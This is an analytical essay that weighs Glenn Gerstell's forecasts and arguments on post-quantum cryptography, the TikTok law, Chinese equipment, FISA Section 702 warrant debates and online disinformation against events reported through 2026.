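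Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to Anthropic (2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them promptly to the US government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

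The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption was imminent. The companies did not specify in their statement which systems are affected. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. The Financial Times reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Prince and the Financial Times could both be right, because a discovery can greatly reduce the computation an attack needs without making the attack practical. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes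 that researchers expect such attacks to improve.

Gerstell was right that current encryption might fail before most of its users had replaced it, but he was wrong about who would find the weakness. He imagined one state keeping the secret for years. Instead, two companies made similar discoveries separately and told their government, which warned others. That they did so separately suggests that a rival could make the same discovery and that such a secret would be hard to keep. The US government still knew about the weaknesses before the public did, so it had a small version of the advantage Gerstell described, at least for that period. The companies won't say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

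Gerstell called the move to quantum-resistant encryption "theoretical and thus uncertain", and expected it to take decades. It stopped being theoretical in August 2024, when NIST published its first three finished standards. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The NSA's existing deadline of 1 January 2027 covers new equipment for national security systems. Organisations with older equipment will take longer, and a new cipher can't protect messages an adversary has already recorded.

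Some uncertainty remains about the replacements. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The attack affected no system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms and can discard weak ones. He added that this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on. To prepare for surprises, the NSA also wants operators to be able to replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything around it.

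Gerstell's remark that government still led in cryptography is harder to judge. He had good reason to know in 2019, and he later served on a committee on the future of encryption, according to the American Academy of Diplomacy. The December findings don't show that the agency had fallen behind, because governments can hide what they know. Mathematicians at GCHQ worked out the principles of public-key encryption, which includes RSA, in the early 1970s, but Britain did not admit it until 1997.

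### TikTok

In February 2023 Congress was considering a national ban on TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In his *New York Times* article *A TikTok ban won’t solve our problems*, Gerstell agreed that a ban would immediately remove the security concerns about the app. The FBI and the intelligence agencies feared that China would make ByteDance hand over Americans' personal data or push disinformation. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to supply information relevant to national security. Gerstell knew of no evidence that ByteDance had done so, but the company had admitted firing employees who snooped on users, including journalists.

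He opposed a ban mainly because of its wider effects. Other countries would see little difference between an American ban and China's own censorship, he argued, and China might retaliate. A ban would also weaken the economic ties between the two countries, which he thought made China hesitate to antagonise a country that took 17 per cent of its trade and owed it almost a trillion dollars. Russia had invaded Ukraine a year earlier despite its large energy trade with Europe, which is evidence against relying on such ties.

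Gerstell's argument about data was better. If Congress banned TikTok, China could still legally buy almost unlimited information about Americans from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal records. A general privacy law would restrict the brokers as well as TikTok and any later app, whoever owned it, so he wanted Congress to pass one. His second choice was a sale of TikTok to an American company, and his third was an agreement that put Americans in charge of the app's data and content. He would accept a ban only if all of these failed.

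But a privacy law, Gerstell's preferred remedy, would have done little about propaganda, although the oversight agreement he ranked lower would have addressed it. In March 2023 senators asked Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, whether China could use TikTok during an invasion of Taiwan to persuade Americans that their country should stay out. Wray said it could, and that the FBI might see few outward signs. Gerstell had conceded that Chinese manipulation of the app could be especially harmful "in a time of crisis".

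Congress chose something close to his second option. In April 2024 it gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. If ByteDance didn't sell, app stores would have to drop TikTok. The same package addressed part of the gap he had identified by barring data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other foreign adversaries, but it did not include the general privacy law.

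Gerstell had doubted that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, would let the government prohibit a major communications platform. On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent. The justices assumed that the amendment applied but found that the risk of China collecting data on 170 million American users justified the law, without relying on the danger of propaganda. They also held that Congress did not have to choose the least restrictive remedy, so the law could stand even if milder rules on data were possible. They did not decide whether a privacy law would have been wiser.

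President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement while his administration arranged a sale. Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It's Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025) reported that the Chinese government had approved a deal in December 2025, and argued that the deal made the main concerns about the app worse. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, and users stayed on the same app. In July 2026 Techdirt reported that government lawyers had cleared TikTok for federal devices, although an earlier law banning it there was still in force. Techdirt's founder, Mike Masnick, took the general lack of concern as a sign that the threat had never been real. But politicians may just have lost interest, which would not show whether the danger was real. A complete sale would have been a better test of Gerstell's second option.

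### Chinese equipment

Gerstell was more willing to restrict Chinese hardware. In the TikTok article he wrote that limits on telecommunications equipment from Huawei and drones from DJI arguably made sense where a ban was the only practical way to control the risk. He thought such limits would do less to separate the two economies than banning an app that a third of Americans used to express themselves.

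In the 2019 essay, Gerstell noted that even the Five Eyes countries disagreed over the risk of using Huawei equipment in 5G mobile networks, and he doubted that these allies would always act together in cyberspace. The disagreement over Huawei did not last, as Britain decided in July 2020 to remove the company's equipment from its 5G networks by the end of 2027, and Canada announced a ban in 2022.

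In *How to keep China out of the Pentagon's weapons*, a Defense One article about Chinese parts in American weapons, he and Andrea McFeely argued that the military should borrow from cybersecurity. The idea fits the prediction in his 2019 essay that organisations would stop treating network defence and supplier checks as separate jobs. The comparison is limited because a company can often patch software within days, while the Pentagon may need years to replace a part in weapons already in service.

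## Surveillance law and online disinformation

In the 2019 essay, Gerstell wanted companies to make more data available to the government, with safeguards. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) was already an arrangement of this kind. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. As the NSA's general counsel, Gerstell had to make sure the agency followed it. Since leaving, he has defended it against people who want judges to have more control over how the FBI uses the collected communications.

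### How Section 702 works

Congress passed FISA in 1978, after a Senate investigation found that the government had spied on Americans for their political views. Ordinarily the government must convince the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works in secret, that each target is probably a foreign power or working for one. The Bush administration complained that this took too many resources when the target was abroad, and Congress added Section 702 in 2008. The procedure, which the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) sets out in detail, has four main steps:

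1. The attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification. It contains rules for choosing targets, for limiting what agencies keep about Americans, and for searching the stored messages.
2. The surveillance court checks these rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and can approve them for up to a year. It does not approve individual targets.
3. The agencies choose the targets, who must be foreigners they reasonably believe to be abroad. The purpose must be to obtain foreign intelligence, but the agencies need not suspect the person of any wrongdoing.
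4. The government directs a phone, email or cloud company to hand over the target's communications. The company can object before the surveillance court, which can hold it in contempt if it disobeys an order.

The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They are not allowed to target Americans, but they collect both sides of a target's conversations, including those with Americans. Officials call this incidental collection. A US-person query is a search of the stored messages for an American's name, email address or other identifier. "US person" covers permanent residents and American companies as well as citizens.

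Suppose a buyer in Dubai purchases electronics for a foreign missile programme and uses an American email service. The NSA targets the buyer, and the email company hands over the buyer's messages, including a price list from a parts dealer in Ohio. The NSA now has that email but not the rest of the dealer's inbox, and no judge has considered either person. If the buyer is relevant to a full FBI national security investigation, the FBI gets the messages too. An FBI agent on the case can later search them for the dealer's email address and find the price list. The agent needs approval for that search from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer, but not from a judge.

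### Gerstell's case against a warrant

In February 2024, two months before Section 702 was due to expire, Gerstell argued in *Why a Warrant Requirement for 702 Searches Will Do More Harm* (2024), an article for the legal site Lawfare, that the FBI should not need a warrant to search messages collected under the law. Because the FBI already holds the messages lawfully and a query collects nothing new, he denied that a query was surveillance. He wrote that every court to rule expressly on the question had found that the FBI needed no warrant, including the surveillance court in 2015, 2018, 2022 and 2023. In 2019, a federal appeals court suggested that some queries might need one but left the question open.

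He also argued that queries reveal little. In 2022 the FBI received the messages of only about 3 per cent of targets, roughly 7,900 foreigners. Its database contains an American's emails only if that American was in direct contact with a target. Most queries find nothing. When a query finds something, the agent first sees only how often the person appears and in what kind of contact, and must meet further requirements to read the messages.

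Gerstell then considered what an agent would have to show a judge. Under the existing standard, the agent would have to show only that the query was likely to find foreign intelligence, and the judge would almost always accept the agent's sworn statement. Gerstell called that "mostly privacy theater". If the standard were instead probable cause that the American was a foreign agent, or that the search would find evidence of a crime, the agent could rarely meet it early in an investigation, when the database is most useful. The FBI might then fail to notice Americans whom a foreign spy was trying to blackmail.

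His main example was a ransomware attack on a hospital. The FBI might immediately search for signs that the gang planned to attack other hospitals in the same chain, or to publish medical records. Attackers can switch servers within hours, but a warrant takes days. About half of all FBI queries apparently concerned cyberattacks, and he expected the bureau to run "at least tens of thousands" of queries a year even under tighter rules.

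Gerstell thought the risks were unequal because Congress can fix a faulty social programme but can't undo the harm from a mistake in security law. He recommended more oversight, stricter approvals, more audits, better training and fewer staff with permission to search, instead of a warrant. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had also called a warrant requirement "unjustified", as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Key US Intelligence Tool Set to Expire* (2023) reports.

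### What courts and critics have answered

Gerstell's summary of the case law was accurate when he wrote it, but a federal judge in New York has since ruled the other way in the case of Agron Hasbajrami. Hasbajrami, a permanent resident, was arrested in 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan, and pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. The government revealed only after his sentencing that some of its evidence came from Section 702. In 2019 the appeals court found the collection lawful but said a query was a separate event that must itself be reasonable. It compared the collected data to a mobile phone, which police may seize during an arrest but need a warrant to search. The comparison is a direct answer to Gerstell's point that the FBI is only looking at its own files.

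The trial judge then held that queries using an American's identifier presumptively require a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) calls this the first such ruling by any federal court. The judge accepted a foreign intelligence exception, but only where getting a warrant would hinder the government. Agents had run queries about Hasbajrami over many months, so she found it "simply inconceivable" that a warrant would have hindered them. She still declined to suppress the evidence, because the agents had followed rules that the surveillance court had approved.

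Judge Hall's ruling wouldn't necessarily affect the hospital example, because her exception allows for urgent searches. Some critics think the exception is too broad, since the government can easily claim that a case is urgent. Her conclusion also "stands alone", according to a critical commentary in Lawfare, and the surveillance court held again in 2024 that no warrant was necessary. The appeals court heard arguments in the case for a second time on 28 April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026), and has apparently not ruled yet.

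In 2023 the three-member majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, warned that the collected messages can include details of Americans' health, finances and political views. Gerstell called this kind of statement "disingenuous if not misleading", because Americans were unlikely to discuss such things with foreign security targets. But his examples of targets were terrorists, spies and criminals, and the law covers many other foreigners. The Brennan Center for Justice (2026) quotes the board's observation that ordinary Americans may be in contact with targets "for business or personal reasons". Gerstell's reply is strongest for the FBI, which gets only the messages relevant to its most serious investigations, but the NSA and CIA also run US-person queries.

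The FBI's record is the best reason to doubt that internal rules are enough. According to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, its staff ran more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules, including searches for Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the attack on the Capitol, journalists and donors to a congressional campaign. The surveillance court described "persistent and widespread violations". In an interview with The Cipher Brief, Gerstell said the FBI had greatly restricted its queries in late 2021 after such criticism. By the FBI's count, US-person queries fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, which supports his account. They rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

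These figures also undermine his practical objection. He had expected tens of thousands of queries a year, but there are only a few thousand. The board's majority wanted to require a court order only if a query found something, before an agent read the content. If Gerstell is right that most queries find nothing, the court would have to consider only a fraction of them.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, also has a good answer to the hospital example. The warrant proposals it supports would exempt searches for an attack's technical signature and searches of metadata, such as which machines contacted each other. A company under attack could also consent to the query (CDT, 2025). Consent is less useful when the FBI has to check dozens of possible victims overnight, or can't reveal what it knows. But Congress could write an emergency exception for those cases,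 and Gerstell did not explain why that would fail.

### What Congress did

Congress mostly chose Gerstell's approach. On 20 April 2024 it extended Section 702 for two years, after a proposed warrant requirement fell one vote short in the House. The law required a supervisor or lawyer to approve most FBI searches for US persons, and the FBI's deputy director to approve searches for politicians or journalists. It also added annual training and penalties for improper searches, and barred most searches that looked only for evidence of a crime.

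Congress also widened the programme, allowing agencies to collect information on the international drug trade and to compel help from many businesses that merely have access to communications equipment. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) counts 56 changes in all and reports that supporters and critics disagree about what the query figures show.

Section 702 came up for renewal again on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it first by ten days and then by 45. Between the two extensions, the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal that increased criminal penalties and required a written statement for each FBI search of Americans' information (ABC News, 2026). The Senate declined to take up the bill, and the law lapsed on 12 June.

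One reason was a secret opinion the surveillance court had issued on 17 March. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the programme who has read the opinion, told colleagues that it described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights (Wyden, 2026). According to The American Prospect (2026), the court ordered the agencies to rebuild filtering tools to comply with the rules on searching for Americans' information. If staff used the tools to get round those rules, the official count of queries may be too low.

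The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish the opinion by mid-May, but it refused. In October Laperruque (2026) argued in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that continuing to withhold it was illegal. The secrecy makes Gerstell's alternative to a warrant hard to assess, because outsiders cannot tell whether the 2024 safeguards failed or helped to expose the problem. Gerstell himself argued in 2016 that the public would understand the NSA better if people could read more of the court's orders.

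The other reason was President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democratic support for renewal collapsed, and even the Republican leader in the Senate said "We don't need a weaponized DNI" (McDaniel, 2026). The choice shows a weakness in Gerstell's position that has little to do with the FBI's past mistakes. Approvals, audits and training depend on the people who run the agencies much more than a judge's approval does.

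The agencies are still collecting because, under transitional rules, an order from the surveillance court remains valid until it expires, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The current order expires on 17 March 2027, after which the government would generally need a separate order for each target.

In November senior intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law, and some members hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted a vote before the new Congress arrived in January. Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform. Joel (2026) argues that Congress has options between a full warrant and the existing rules.

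Gerstell had also written about surveillance whose subjects would be Americans. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, CSIS published his commentary *Public Surveillance to Keep Us Healthy and Protect Our Privacy*. Its title pairs surveillance with privacy, which he later tried to reconcile in his defence of Section 702, where agencies collect widely under rules that restrict how they use the results. But a health programme that tracks infections has to collect Americans' data deliberately, whereas Section 702 collects it as a by-product. People may also refuse to take part in a health programme if they don't trust the government to keep its promises.

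### Disinformation and loss of trust

The fourth consequence Gerstell described in his 2019 essay also involved trust. He wrote that online falsehoods could damage democratic institutions and therefore every other response. Larger budgets, stricter security rules and closer work with companies all need public support, which people are unlikely to give a government they think is illegitimate.

He developed the argument in a *New Yorker* article in November 2020. He called online disinformation a continuing threat to the country and asked Congress to amend Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. He wanted to impose some liability on platforms "in a manner that neither cripples them nor allows them to remain unaccountable" (The Washington Times, 2020). He also wanted Congress to make "knowing falsehoods" illegal, and thought it could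 do so without violating the First Amendment.

Both proposals have legal problems. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices refused to treat a statement as unprotected merely because it was false. Changing Section 230 would do little about many false claims, because they break no law. A false post about vaccines, for example, usually defames nobody, so nobody could sue the platform over it even without Section 230's protection.

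By spring 2021 he had narrowed the idea of a ban. In testimony to a House Armed Services subcommittee on 30 April, he suggested outlawing certain deliberate falsehoods about elections, such as lies about where to vote, much as the law already punishes false police reports. *Statement of Glenn S. Gerstell* (2021) is his fullest treatment of the subject. He defined disinformation as false information that someone spreads knowingly, or at least recklessly, in order to mislead, which excludes jokes and honest mistakes.

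Gerstell told the subcommittee that distrust could reduce support for defence budgets and make it harder to recruit soldiers. He cited a survey in which confidence in the military had fallen from 70 per cent in 2018 to 56 per cent. He admitted there was "no way of knowing" how much of the decline in trust came from online falsehoods, but thought it was common sense that they were a key element. This is the weakest step in his argument, because the same years included a pandemic and a bitterly disputed election, and people who already distrust the government may be more willing to believe lies about it.

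Gerstell expected foreign states to extend their disinformation as they had extended their hacking, because they faced few consequences for either. They might move beyond elections and spread doubt about Boeing's aircraft or the water supply, or send people false escape routes during a hurricane. AI would let them produce fake video that was "probably undetectable", such as a faked sex scandal days before an election. He also thought people might respond by doubting everything, including real footage and official warnings.

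Gerstell's remedies for disinformation included more openness about how platforms recommend posts, AI tools to detect doctored images, and lessons in civics and digital literacy, which he thought might have the deepest effect. He also suggested a national disinformation centre inside the intelligence community, modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center.

### The free-speech objection

Critics object most to giving security agencies a part in such work. The First Amendment restrains the government but not private companies, so a platform may delete a post that no official could ban. If officials work closely enough with the platform, however, the deletion may be the government's decision. Glennon (2022), writing in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, argues that this had already happened. He describes security agencies and the dominant platforms as so entwined that they are hard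 to separate, and cites posts about COVID-19 and news reports about Hunter Biden, a son of former president Joe Biden. Siegel (2023) made the charge more polemically to a Senate committee, calling technology executives "de facto wartime information commissars". In a 2024 case, the Supreme Court declined to decide how far officials may go because the people suing had not shown that the government caused their injuries.

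Gerstell acknowledged part of this problem. He wanted neither the government nor companies to be "the final arbiter of the truth", and argued that a line may be worth drawing even if it is hard to draw. He also pointed out that the First Amendment applies only to government, which supports leaving decisions to the platforms but doesn't help his case if an intelligence agency is advising them. He did not say whether his centre would contact platforms about particular posts. A centre that only studied foreign campaigns and published its findings would avoid most of Glennon's objection.

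The government briefly had something similar in the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened in 2022. In 2025 the office's director announced plans to break it up. OODA Loop's *Keep Social Media Channels Open; Warts and All* notes that the State Department's office for countering foreign manipulation has closed too. Companies now do more of the public reporting.

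### Influence campaigns in 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

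Gerstell was right that hostile states would use AI for this purpose, but these campaigns don't look much like the sudden, undetectable fake he described. The Russians combined AI with a much older method, a respectable-looking front organisation. The comments that AI could produce most easily had the least visible effect. Official denials show that a claim reached the authorities, but they don't show that many people believed it or trusted their government less afterwards.

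Another Iranian campaign looks larger. According to an opinion article in The Washington Times (2026), a Clemson University study from March found at least 62 accounts linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard whose operators posed as people in Texas and California. The accounts published nearly 60,000 posts claiming that American strikes on Iran betrayed American voters. This fits Gerstell's forecast that such campaigns would go beyond elections. The researchers thought the accounts could "gain meaningful influence", but the article gives only their potential audience, which was in the millions.

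OpenAI's report may also understate how useful AI is to propagandists. The company can study only people who use its own products, and a careful operator can run an open-weight model privately, where no company can see the work or cut off access.
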